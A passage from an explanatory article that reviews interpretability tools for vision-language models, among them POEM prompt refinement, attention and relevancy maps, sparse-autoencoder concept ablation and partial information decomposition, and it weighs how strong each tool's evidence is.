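| Use the new prompt on clips with harsh words and no smile | Little change | More "negative" answers |

The further rise to 82% is weaker evidence that the model used smiles, because worked examples also show it what the crowd workers counted as "neutral" and how to format its answer. That information alone could have raised accuracy just as much.

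### "Uh" and hesitation

In the second case study, an engineer was building an assistant that helps people with tasks while they wear an augmented-reality headset. The model had to classify a cook's utterances as questions, answers, confirmations, hesitations or descriptions of the cook's own actions.

At first the model predicted "Confirmation" and "Answer" far too often and almost never predicted "Self Description". The engineer read some of its rationales next to the clips and found that they described the scene and the speech well enough but got the meanings of the classes wrong. The engineer then added a definition and a worked example for each of the five classes. The definitions helped, and the examples helped more. The second language model also got the meaning of "Self Description" wrong when it wrote the rationales for the examples, so the engineer had to correct those rationales.

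In the remaining errors, the model had predicted "Hesitation" and the text had apparently dominated. The pattern table listed the concept "uh", which covered "uh" and "oh", with a high error rate. According to the engineer, the model treated any such word as a sign that the cook didn't want to continue, and ignored everything else. The engineer used POEM to write principles to counter this. Over the whole case study, accuracy rose from 40% to 75%.

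The diagnosis is believable, particularly because cooks in the WTaG videos speak so briefly. Bao and colleagues report a median of three words per utterance, so an "uh" can be a third of an utterance. The transcript also omits the timing and tone that help a listener tell a long, doubtful "uh" from a quick "uh, yes".

The case study doesn't test the diagnosis directly, though this would be easy to do. The engineer could delete "uh" from the transcripts of the misclassified clips to see whether the model still answered "Hesitation", then insert it into clear confirmations such as "yes, done" to see whether the answer changed. As a comparison, the engineer could do the same with a harmless word such as "so".

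Text dominance isn't necessarily a fault on this dataset either. Bao and colleagues gave an earlier release of GPT-3.5 the dialogue with and without information about the video. It recognised the cook's intent about as well from the dialogue alone as it did with the added information. A list of detected objects improved performance slightly, while general descriptions of the scene worsened it. So the problem in the "uh" clips may be that the model misinterpreted the words, and telling it to rely more on the picture might not help.

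### How much the accuracy figures show

The 35-point rise in the cooking case reflects the combined effect of definitions, examples and principles, and the definitions alone could account for much of it. The boundary between "Answer" and "Self Description" is a convention of the people who labelled the data, so a model can't infer it from the video, however well it combines words and pictures.

Both case studies also measured accuracy on clips that had influenced the prompt. He and colleagues divided each dataset into a quarter for trying out prompts, half for worked examples and a quarter for testing. The principles came from errors in the first quarter, and POEM chose worked examples similar to clips in that quarter, so scores on that quarter are likely to be too high. Neither case study reports separate accuracy for the test quarter. The closest thing to a test on new data was several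 clips the engineer added from another project, which the final prompt classified correctly.

Small improvements may also be luck. Suppose a new principle raised accuracy on 100 clips from 70% to 74%. The new prompt might have corrected ten answers and spoiled six. If corrections and spoiled answers were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. A rise to 82%, with 16 answers corrected and four spoiled, would be harder to dismiss, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

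The POEM case studies report a single accuracy for each prompt. Repeated runs would show how much that accuracy varies when nothing changes. Bao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should remove randomness, and they ran each method three times.

The case studies also don't compare POEM's users with anyone who improved a prompt without it. An engineer who read 20 of the wrong "Hesitation" answers in a spreadsheet might well have noticed "uh". Another comparison, similar to the controls in MultiViz's retraining test, would add an irrelevant principle of similar length, such as one about the speaker's clothing, and three randomly chosen examples.

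Comparing POEM with automatic methods would also be useful, as these have developed since He and colleagues presented POEM at the IEEE Pacific Visualization Symposium in April 2025. *Multimodal Prompt Optimization* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends automatic prompt improvement from text to several modalities. If a method like this reached 82% on the sentiment clips without anyone identifying a problem with smiles, the expert's improvement would be weaker evidence that smiles had been the problem. POEM could still be worth using, because a person who understands an error can judge whether it will matter in a new setting.

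### Interviews with three more experts

He and colleagues also interviewed two academic researchers and an industry research scientist. All three had experience writing prompts and training or adapting multimodal models, but none had used POEM before. After an introduction and a demonstration, they explored the system with real data while thinking aloud.

All three experts thought POEM made improving a prompt more efficient than their usual approach of checking overall accuracy and trying changes by hand. One found the recommended principles and examples a good source of new ideas. Another, who usually lost track of earlier prompts after several rounds, liked having a record of them. These reports of convenience are believable, but the experts had no task with a correct answer, so we can't tell from the interviews whether they understood the model better.

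One expert said that being able to check individual clips greatly increased their trust in the system and in their own prompts. Access to the original video is a good reason for more trust, if people use it. But trust can also grow without understanding, as confidence did in Hong and Roth's experiment with written explanations.

The experts also suggested letting users compare several models, find clips by describing them, and get help spotting contradictions in the rationales they had edited. One asked for a visible link between each principle and the clips it came from. That link would also make the accuracy figures more informative, because users could leave those clips out when checking whether the principle worked.

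## LVLM-Interpret and VisualScratchpad: viewing attention and internal concepts

POEM works from a model's answers and written reasons, so it can't show what happened between input and output. Other tools display the model's internal activity. Most start with attention, because the model already computes attention weights and they are easy to draw as a heatmap over a picture.

### Attention with three tokens

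Suppose the clip of the smiling reviewer consists of just three tokens: an image patch showing the smile, the word "boring", and the position where the model will write its answer. The model compares a vector from the answer position, the query $q$, with a vector from each token, the key $k_j$. A better match gives a higher score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

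$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each token also has a value vector, and the model adds up the values in proportion to the weights. To keep the example small, let each value be a single number that raises or lowers the score of the answer "negative":

| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
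| Smile patch | 1.79 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.06 |
| "boring" | 1.10 | 0.3 | +2.0 | +0.60 |
| Answer position | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.54. An attention map would colour the smile twice as strongly as "boring", although "boring" is what pushes the result towards "negative".

If we block the smile, the other two weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25, and the score rises to 1.5. The smile was therefore lowering the score by 0.96. Most of that reduction came from the weight the smile took from "boring", and hardly any came from the smile's own value. The heatmap shows only the 0.6, so a user can't tell from it whether the smile raised or lowered the score.

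Real models run many such calculations, called heads, in every layer. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 heads, so it produces 1,024 attention maps for every word it generates.

### From attention maps to relevancy maps and causal graphs

*VL-InterpreT* (2022), by Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, was an early interactive tool for browsing these maps. A user clicks a word to see the attention between it and each part of the image, or clicks an image patch to see the attention between it and each word. A grid with one cell per head helps the user choose which heads to inspect. It can show, for example, how closely each head's map for a person matches that person's outline in the picture. In the model they examined, the average correlation was below 0.1 in the early layers and above 0.5 in the middle and later ones. Another view plots the vectors for words and patches in two dimensions.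 In one example, the patch closest to the word "plants" showed plants in a different photograph.

The researchers used the maps to suggest why the model made mistakes. When asked about the colour of someone's attire, the model answered "white", and the heatmap highlighted white feathers instead of a maroon dress. The model plausibly based its answer on the feathers, and recolouring them would have tested this.

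*LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) extended attention maps to chat models such as LLaVA. The tool also includes a simple image editor, relevancy maps and causal graphs.

A relevancy map combines attention with gradients. The program passes the score of a chosen output word back through the layers to find how fast that score changes with each attention weight. It multiplies each weight by this gradient, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and accumulates the result across layers:

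$$\bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_{h}\bigl[\max(0,\ A \odot \nabla A)\bigr], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

$R$ starts with each token relevant only to itself. At the end, the row for the output word holds a score for every input token, and the tool stretches the scores for image patches over the picture.

In the three-token example, the gradients are the values. "Boring" gets a relevancy of 0.6. The smile's product is negative (−0.06), so its relevancy is zero. This map is better than the attention map because it highlights the word that produced the answer. But it leaves the smile blank, although blocking the smile would change the score by 0.96. A relevancy map shows only support for an answer, so a single map can't reveal a conflict between modalities as the signed scores in M2Lens can.

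The causal graph is meant to find a small set of image patches that would change the answer if someone masked them. When LLaVA answers that a man's shirt is yellow, for example, LVLM-Interpret takes the 50 patches with the highest attention values for "yellow" and runs a causal-discovery algorithm on the last layer's attention matrix. The algorithm removes the direct connection between a patch and "yellow" if the link between them disappears once it accounts for other patches. The tool draws the remaining connections as a tree with "yellow" at the root, and the user can move outwards to include more patches.

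The name "causal graph" is easy to misread because the algorithm infers the graph from attention values in one layer, without masking anything. In the yellow shirt example, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues show the patches found at four distances from the root, but they don't show LLaVA's answer with those patches masked.

### The truck door and the shirt

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues tried LVLM-Interpret on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They showed the model a photograph of a garbage truck and asked both whether the door was open and whether it was closed. LLaVA answered yes to both questions. For the words "open" and "closed", relevancy was higher on the text than on the image, and the researchers concluded that LLaVA was prioritizing the text.

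In another photograph, where a man wore a yellow shirt, relevancy was higher on the image, and LLaVA kept answering "yellow" when the researchers rephrased the question. When they edited the shirt to be purple or green, the answer changed to match.

The edit is stronger evidence than the heatmap because it changes the shirt's colour but not the question or the rest of the photograph. The heatmap can't rule out that LLaVA was guessing a common shirt colour. The edit can, because a guess would have stayed the same. It shows that the shirt's colour affected the answer, but not which patches or layers LLaVA used.

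The contradictory answers about the truck are strong evidence, and they would be just as convincing without the relevancy scores, which are hard to interpret. If a question contains the word "open" and the answer repeats it, we would expect some relevance on the text, even from a model that uses the image of the door. "What color is the man's shirt?" doesn't contain the answer, so the two cases differ in more than how much LLaVA relied on the image. Asking whether the door was open or closed, and then editing the door in the image, would have made a fairer comparison.

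### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued for years about whether attention explains a model's answers. Recent experiments support both sides, partly because they test different claims.

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that attention maps can identify parts of an image that a model needs. Its model has a component called a visual grounder, whose attention selects regions of the image. Masking the regions with the most attention cut accuracy on a visual benchmark from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. This evidence is limited to that component and that benchmark.

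Maps from ordinary models do worse. *AnswerMap* (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-VL-4B, using questions that the model had answered correctly. The researchers divided each image into 64 cells, greyed out the eight with the highest scores and asked again. TextVQA asks about writing in photographs, while GQA asks about objects and how they relate. The table gives the share of answers that changed:

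| How the researchers chose the cells | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Raw attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Relevancy map | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |

LVLM-Interpret adapts the relevancy method, so this supports preferring its relevancy maps to its attention maps. On GQA, raw attention was no better than chance. One reason is that much of the attention goes to "sinks", tokens that receive high weights whatever the question. The smile patch in the three-token example behaves like a sink, with a large weight and almost no value.

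Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested the kind of chest X-ray heatmap that Agarwal warned about. They covered each of 256 patches in turn and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. The correlation between this fall and the patch's attention was −0.10 for the medical model MedGemma and +0.06 for the same model on a second set of X-rays, so a doctor could learn almost nothing from attention about which patches mattered. For another model, LLaVA-RAD, the correlation was +0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time from the text alone, so a heatmap of the X-ray could explain little about its answers.

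Their comparison with radiologists' outlines is less informative. MedGemma's best attention maps placed only 21% of their weight inside the outlined area, but so did a conventional X-ray classifier that the researchers treat as a successful control.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, found that a concentrated attention map doesn't make a correct answer more likely, although people also use these maps to judge whether to trust an answer. In three open-weight models, the correlation between correctness and how fragmented the attention was was only 0.001. The models still needed the information in the patches with the most attention, since masking the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11 in PaliGemma. *Seeing but Not Believing* similarly reports that the deeper layers of many models attend to the right part of the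 image even when the answer is wrong.

Much also depends on which heads go into the map. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, select heads by estimating what would happen to a word's score if the model couldn't use a head's attention to a set of patches $R$:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}$$

$G_j$ is the gradient for token $j$, and $\bar{G}$ is the average gradient, weighted by attention. For the smile, this gives $0.6 \times (-0.1 - 0.54)/0.4 = -0.96$, which is exactly the effect of blocking it. In a real network the formula is only approximate, but it takes much less computation than blocking every head separately. When LLaVA-1.5 wrote the word "sheep" in a caption, the method kept 71 of the 1,024 heads. In tests on six models, blocking the selected heads affected the word more than blocking heads chosen by any of five other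 rules.

Wahba and colleagues also found that the map for "a" in "a horse" already highlights the horse. A user who clicks only on nouns may therefore miss the point where the model started using the relevant part of the picture.

### Concepts inside the vision encoder

Even a perfect attention map would show only where the model got its information. If the map highlights a hand in a knitted glove, the model may have detected a hand, a glove or wool. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), by Lim, Choi and colleagues, is designed to show which concepts the vision encoder detected there, and it lets users remove them.

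The tool uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each patch's vector as a combination of many simpler parts. The encoder, CLIP, represents each patch with a vector $z$ of 1,024 numbers, and single numbers in it often respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder expands the vector into 32,768 numbers, called latents, and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top} z), \qquad \hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} h$$

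ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total activation in $h$, so only a few latents should be active for each patch. Ideally, each latent then stands for one concept. A person names that concept after looking at the images that activate the latent most, so a label such as "glove" is that person's interpretation of the images, much like the feature names in the MultiViz study.

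Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders for six of CLIP's 24 layers on ImageNet photographs. Latents in early layers responded to colours and simple textures, those in middle layers to objects, and those in late layers to whole scenes. The case studies use layer 18, where the latents correspond well to objects.

A picture can activate a great many latents, so the tool ranks them for each word of the question or answer. It takes the attention from that word to every patch, averaged over all layers and heads, and uses it to weight the activations. Here is an invented example with four patches:

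| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Plain average | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from "hand" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| "Glove" latent | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| "Wood" latent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The wooden table covers more of the picture, so "wood" has the higher plain average. Weighting by attention moves "glove" to the top.

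This ranking is limited because it relies on attention. It averages over every head, including the many that have little effect on the word, and a concept in a patch with low attention may never appear near the top. But the ranking only needs to suggest candidates, which the user can then test by ablation.

### Choosing what to remove

A single concept often spreads over several latents. If a user removes one latent for "chair", another may still carry enough of the concept to produce the same answer. VisualScratchpad therefore has a heatmap with words as rows and latents as columns, which helps users find groups to remove together:

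1. The program discards the 2% of latents that are active most often and the 2% with the highest average activation, since these tend to mix unrelated things.
2. For each word, it takes the 20 latents with the highest attention-weighted activation, then merges the lists. A 30-word caption gives between 20 columns, if every word has the same list, and 600, if no two words share a latent.
3. It places latents with similar patterns across the words next to each other.

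The user selects a cluster and sets its latents to zero. The autoencoder rebuilds the patch vectors without them, and the model answers again. The user can also increase a latent's value.

In one test, the model's caption for an underwater photograph covered four topics, and the heatmap contained four matching clusters. Removing each cluster removed only the part of the caption about that topic. This is good evidence that each cluster affected a specific part of the output, because general damage to the image would probably have disturbed the other topics too.

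### The glove, the walker and the duck

Lim and colleagues describe three kinds of failure in LLaVA-Next-8B, with one image for each. Two of the images come from MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP represents as very similar despite visible differences. MMVP also supplied the test images for LVLM-Interpret. The three cases show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

The first question was whether a cup was on a surface or a hand. LLaVA-Next wrongly answered that it was on a surface, although the attention map highlighted the hand and latents for knitted gloves were active. Lim and colleagues suspect that the model connects the word "hand" poorly with the sight of a glove. When they changed the question to mention "a hand with a mitten", the model answered correctly. But the new wording makes one of the two options more specific, which may hint that it is the right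 one. The truck case showed how easily wording can sway a model of this family. Asking the reworded question about a cup on a table would have shown whether the model now picked the mitten regardless of the image.

In another picture, an elderly person stood with a walking frame, and the model answered that the person was sitting. Latents related to wheelchairs and sitting were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing". This is more direct evidence because the researchers changed the suspected cause inside the model. However, the change took two rounds of removal and there were only two possible answers, so removing the same number of unrelated latents with similar activation would have been a useful comparison.

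The last case used a drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, although latents related to rabbits were also active. When the researchers removed the duck latents and strengthened the rabbit ones, it described a rabbit. Lim and colleagues conclude that a model can hold more visual information than appears in its answer. The active rabbit latents support this, but the changed answer is weaker evidence, because strengthening rabbit latents might make the model describe a rabbit even when the drawing doesn't resemble one. Removing the duck latents alone would have shown whether the original rabbit activity was enough to change the answer.

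All these tests also replace CLIP's vectors with the autoencoder's imperfect copies. A careful user would first run the model on the copies without removing anything, to check that the answer stays the same.

### What different ablations settle

If removing something changes an answer, and a comparable removal elsewhere doesn't, the answer depended on it for that input. What else we can conclude depends on what was removed. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using GQA questions annotated with the location of the relevant object.

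They first replaced the vectors for the object's patches with the average vector for the whole image, one layer at a time. On questions that depend on finding an object and that the model normally got right, this lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.975 at the most sensitive layer, which is like multiplying the probability by about 0.38. They then left the vectors alone and stopped the answer position from attending to the object. This lowered the log-probability by only 0.074, which is like multiplying the probability by 0.93.

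The model's answer depended on the object, but hardly on the direct link between the two that an attention map shows at any one layer. Information about the object can also reach the answer through other positions, such as the words of the question, or through a different layer. A faint heatmap for the answer word is therefore poor evidence that the model did not use the object.

For questions such as whether a glass bottle is open or closed, even replacing the object's vectors had an effect of only about 0.2. The model answered 90% of these questions correctly and kept about two thirds of that accuracy when the researchers replaced the pictures with plain grey or random noise. A heatmap would still have highlighted some part of the picture for each of these questions.

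### A Sankey diagram of flow inside a model

Another approach is to draw all the routes that information can take through a model. *InTraVisTo* (2025), by Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, does this for text-only language models with a Sankey diagram. The bands run upwards through the layers to the predicted word, passing through attention blocks and feed-forward blocks. The feed-forward blocks transform the vector at each position separately.

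Each block adds an update $\delta$ to the existing vector $x$. The program works backwards from the prediction and gives the update this share of the flow:

$$\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert + \lVert x \rVert}$$

If the existing vector has length 3 and the update has length 1, the update gets 25%. The formula uses only lengths, so this share is the same whether the update strengthens the eventual answer, weakens it or has nothing to do with it. Brunello and colleagues also offer widths based on how similar the two branches' predictions are, which comes closer to what the vectors mean.

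In POEM's Sankey diagram, a band for 20 clips stands for actual clips that a user can open and watch. InTraVisTo uses a formula to assign each band its share, and a different reasonable formula would give different widths for the same computation. The bands add up in both diagrams, but in InTraVisTo they do so only because the program divides up a fixed total.

Brunello and colleagues used the diagram to study a mistake by Mistral-7B. Asked to reverse the digits of 13843234, the model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. Where it should have written "8", the output of the feed-forward block in layer 29 corresponded to "8", but the model wrote "3". The block's share of the flow was 1.7%, while the other shares in that layer were at least 1.8%. The researchers suggest that the model computed the right digit and then lost it, but a gap of 0.1 percentage points is very weak support for this.

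They then inserted the vector for "8" into the model. The output became 432348313, which has the two digits in the right order but an extra "3" at the end. Inserting an "8" at that point can therefore correct the digit, but a strong enough "8" would probably produce an "8" whatever had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that a weak signal from layer 29 caused the mistake.

### Access to the model

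Like MultiViz, these tools need a model's weights, or at least software that exposes its attention, gradients and internal vectors, so they can't explain a model available only through a company's API. The case studies with LVLM-Interpret and VisualScratchpad therefore concern open-weight models, and the failures they revealed may not occur in the strongest closed models.

Some image heatmaps need less access to the model. *AnswerMap* divides an image into eight rows and eight columns and prompts the model with each strip alone to answer whether it contains the object in question. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. This takes 16 calls and works on any model whose API returns token probabilities and accepts long, thin images. The researchers ran it on GPT-6-sol, a closed OpenAI model. In the deletion test on Qwen3-VL-4B,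 greying out the eight highest-scoring cells changed 53.4% of TextVQA answers, more than for any map drawn from the model's internals.

If a picture contains two matching objects, one at the top left and the other at the bottom right, the map also wrongly highlights the empty corners where their rows and columns cross. The map shows where the model recognises something in isolated strips, which may differ from what it used to answer from the whole picture, so users still need the deletion test.

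## Information decomposition: shared, separate and joint evidence in 26 models

Heatmaps and ablations help explain a model's answers one at a time. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, describes a whole set of cases. It divides the information that two inputs provide about a model's answers into shared information, which either input provides, separate information, which only one of them provides, and joint information, which only the two together provide.

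The quantity it divides is $I$, the mutual information between the inputs and the answer, in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. For an image $X_1$, a text $X_2$ and an answer $Y$:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which both inputs carry. $U_1$ is unique to the image and $U_2$ to the text. $S$ is synergistic information, which neither input provides alone. A single input therefore provides its own unique part plus the shared part:

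$$I(X_1;Y) = U_1 + R, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = U_2 + R$$

Adding these two single-input amounts would count $R$ twice, as *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) points out.

### Two cases with fair bits

Suppose half the reviewers in a set of clips smile and say "superb", and the other half frown and say "boring". A model answers "positive" for the first half and "negative" for the second. The face alone determines the answer, and so do the words, so each provides one bit, and together they still provide only one. Subtracting the equation for the image from the first equation gives $U_2 + S = 0$. No term can be negative, so both are zero. By the same argument, $U_1$ is zero, which leaves one bit of redundancy.

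Now suppose faces and words vary independently, and the model detects sarcasm by answering "sarcastic" when exactly one of the two is positive, a rule known as exclusive-or. A smile alone leaves both answers equally likely, and so does the word "boring" alone. Neither input by itself gives any information about the answer, so $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are all zero. The face and the word together determine the answer, so $S$ is one bit.

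### Why redundancy needs a definition

In most cases the three equations can't determine the four unknowns. Suppose the model has to report both the word and the expression, with four equally likely answers. Each input provides one bit, and together they provide two. The equations allow either one unique bit from each input, with no redundancy or synergy, or one redundant bit and one synergistic bit.

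Williams and Beer's original measure gives the second result. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) explains that this measure finds how much information each input provides about each possible answer, takes the smaller amount, and averages over the answers. Here both amounts are one bit, so the measure gives one bit of redundancy, even though the face and the word provide different information.

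A later definition by Bertschinger and colleagues gives the first result, which makes more sense here. It considers every distribution $Q$ in which each input, taken alone, has the same relation to the answer as in the real data. Synergy is the difference between the real total and the smallest total that any such distribution allows:

$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - \min_Q I_Q(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

In the sarcasm example, neither input alone gives any information about the answer, so the answer can be completely random under $Q$. The smallest total is therefore zero, so the whole bit is synergy.

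### Profiling 26 models

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, used this second definition on 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. All the questions were multiple-choice. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers run the model with both inputs, with noise in place of the text, and with noise in place of the image. The noise has the same average and spread as normal input vectors.
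2. They record the probability of each option. If the options together score below 0.3, they substitute equal odds, so that a vague guess doesn't look confident.
3. Small neural networks search for the distribution $Q$ with the smallest total, and the four terms follow from it.

None of these steps uses the correct answers, so the terms describe the model's behaviour whether it is right or wrong.

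Redundant and image-unique information were mostly small. On MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, synergy was high. On Reefknot, which asks about relations between objects, and PMC-VQA, which uses medical images, synergy was lower and text-unique information higher. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models, where 1 would mean that two measures put the models in the same order:

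| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian had more text-unique information. On MMBench, for example, synergy was 1.11 bits for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 for Gemma3-4B. Synergy fell in every family on the harder datasets, but the families kept roughly the same relative positions.

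A high synergy score here can reflect simple visual question answering. When noise replaces the text, the model has neither the question nor the options, so the image alone can hardly indicate whether the model will pick A or C. Image-unique information is therefore bound to be small, and any information from the image that the model uses to answer the question counts as synergy. A model that identifies the colour of a shirt would score high without combining evidence in any interesting way.

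On this reading, high-synergy models should lose more accuracy without the image, and they did. This is a reasonable check that the scores track use of the image, but not a very independent one, because one of the three runs behind each synergy score already replaces the image with noise.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, repeated the analysis on 20 models and six datasets and found the same division between families. Removing the image lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-VL models by 10–15 points on MMBench, POPE and MMStar, but lowered those of Gemma 3 models by less than two. The POPE results are hard to believe, however, because all 20 models scored between 73% and 84% without the image. Half of POPE's correct answers are "no", so a model given only the question should score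 close to 50%.

### When a wrong guess counts as information

One of Xiu and colleagues' examples shows a deeper problem. Four models had to name a US state shown on a map, and all correctly answered Massachusetts. Gemma 3 strongly favoured Vermont when given only the text. The decomposition assigned Gemma 3 a lot of text-unique information and no synergy, and the researchers concluded that the image had overridden the model's mistaken preference.

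If the model answered against the text-only guess, it is odd to count that guess as information about the answer. The formula explains how this happens. Fang and colleagues write out the contribution of one case to the text's single-input amount as

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x_2)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x_2)}{\bar{p}(y)}$$

Here $p(y \mid x_2)$ is the probability of option $y$ in the text-only run, and $\bar{p}(y)$ is its average probability over all cases with both inputs. The formula treats the model's final answer to this question like any other option. If all four options have the same average probability, a text-only run that gives Vermont a probability of 1 contributes two bits, whatever the model answers once it has the map.

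The three equations assume that $p(y \mid x_2)$ is the average of the model's *full* answers over all the images that accompany the text, but a run with noise in place of the image doesn't give that average. Text-unique information may therefore partly measure how confident a model is when it guesses without an image. LLaVA-1.5, for example, becomes much too confident without one. Gemma3-4B had 1.86 bits of text-unique information on PMC-VQA, close to the two-bit maximum for four options, yet Fang and colleagues report that it answered only 43% of those questions correctly.

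A Reefknot question about a car and a window shows the same weakness. With only the image, Gemma3-4B gave each of the four options a probability of 25%, so it favoured none of them. Xiu and colleagues nevertheless attribute 0.57 bits to the image alone, probably because equal odds differ from the model's average answers. Changing the 0.3 threshold or how the inputs were summarised made little difference to the main results, but neither check addresses this problem.

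### Layer by layer

Xiu and colleagues also converted the vectors in intermediate layers into answers, as if each layer were the last. This gave usable results for four of six models. In three of those four, text-unique information grew until the second-to-last layer, then dropped at the last layer, where synergy jumped. When they retrained LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed negligible while they trained only the adapter, and rose once they also trained the language model on visual instructions.

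In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) decomposed the vectors themselves in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They used six types of question from the GQA dataset, with at least 900 correctly answered examples of each. At every layer, they averaged the vectors at the image positions and those at the question positions separately. They then compressed the averages, transformed them to follow bell curves more closely, and calculated the information they contained about the answer.

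Image-unique information was highest in the first layers and then declined. Language-unique information rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up roughly 82% of the total at the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into language early on and reasons mostly in language afterwards.

Wu and colleagues call information "language-unique" if it is found only at the question positions, wherever it came from. In the later layers this can include information from the image, because attention has already copied some into the vectors at those positions. Xiu and colleagues start from the input vectors, before any such mixing, and find that synergy is the largest term in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two teams also used different questions, but their definitions alone could lead Wu and colleagues to count as language-unique what Xiu and colleagues count as synergy.

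To test the translation account, Wu and colleagues blocked attention from question positions to the image in LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that image-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise. All three rose for only two of the six question types, including spatial relations, where they rose by 18%, 26% and 9%. Language-unique information also rose by 8% for spatial relations, although the blocked route was supposed to supply it. Wu and colleagues attribute this rise to compensation by the model, but they had not predicted it, which makes the explanation less convincing. They do not report how many of the model's answers changed.

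Their numbers raise further doubts:

- Their abstract puts synergy below 2% of the total, but the averages in their own table give about 6%, and 11% for questions about categories.
- They define redundancy as the smaller of the two single-input amounts. This should leave one unique term at zero, but the table often shows both above zero. They may have applied the rule to parts of the vectors and added up the results.
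- The totals run from 14 to 32 bits. A choice between four options carries at most two, and 32 bits would be enough to single out one of four billion equally likely answers. They describe $Y$ as a discrete label in one place and as the score of the correct answer in another. A continuous score can carry more bits, but then the totals say little about which answer the model chose.

Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values. The curves had very similar general shapes in the two models, so the pattern is probably not random noise, although a shared flaw in the method would also produce similar curves.

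### Video and sound, given the question

Fang and colleagues' main experiment avoids the problem of hiding the question. They keep the text $T$ in every run and decompose only what video $V$ and audio $A$ add:

$$I(Y; V, A \mid T) = U_{\text{vis}} + U_{\text{aud}} + R + S$$

They applied this to three omni-modal models, using questions about videos of musical performances. The results below are for 1,800 questions meant to require both picture and sound, such as whether the violin is playing the higher pitch. The middle columns are in bits:

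| Model | Video only | Audio only | Synergy | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Redundancy was below 0.01 bits. When every run included the question, information from the picture alone rose from almost nothing to the largest term. This supports reading "synergy" in the 26-model study as ordinary use of the picture.

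Fang and colleagues conclude that the models hardly combine sight and sound. The accuracy figures, which don't rely on the estimator, also suggest this. Removing the audio lowered accuracy by only two to four points, though the drop was 13 to 26 points on questions about sound. Swapping videos between questions also lowered accuracy more than swapping soundtracks did. But some of the questions may be answerable from the picture alone, and ignoring the sound on those would not be a flaw.

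The values in bits are less reliable. The prompts offer at most four options, so video and audio can't provide more than two bits, but the terms add up to between 2.0 and 2.4.

In one example, the researchers kept the same video and sound but switched from asking about the violin's pitch to asking which instrument was playing. Synergy in the late layers fell, as it should if the measure works, because a viewer can identify a violin from the picture alone.

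### Disagreement has no term of its own

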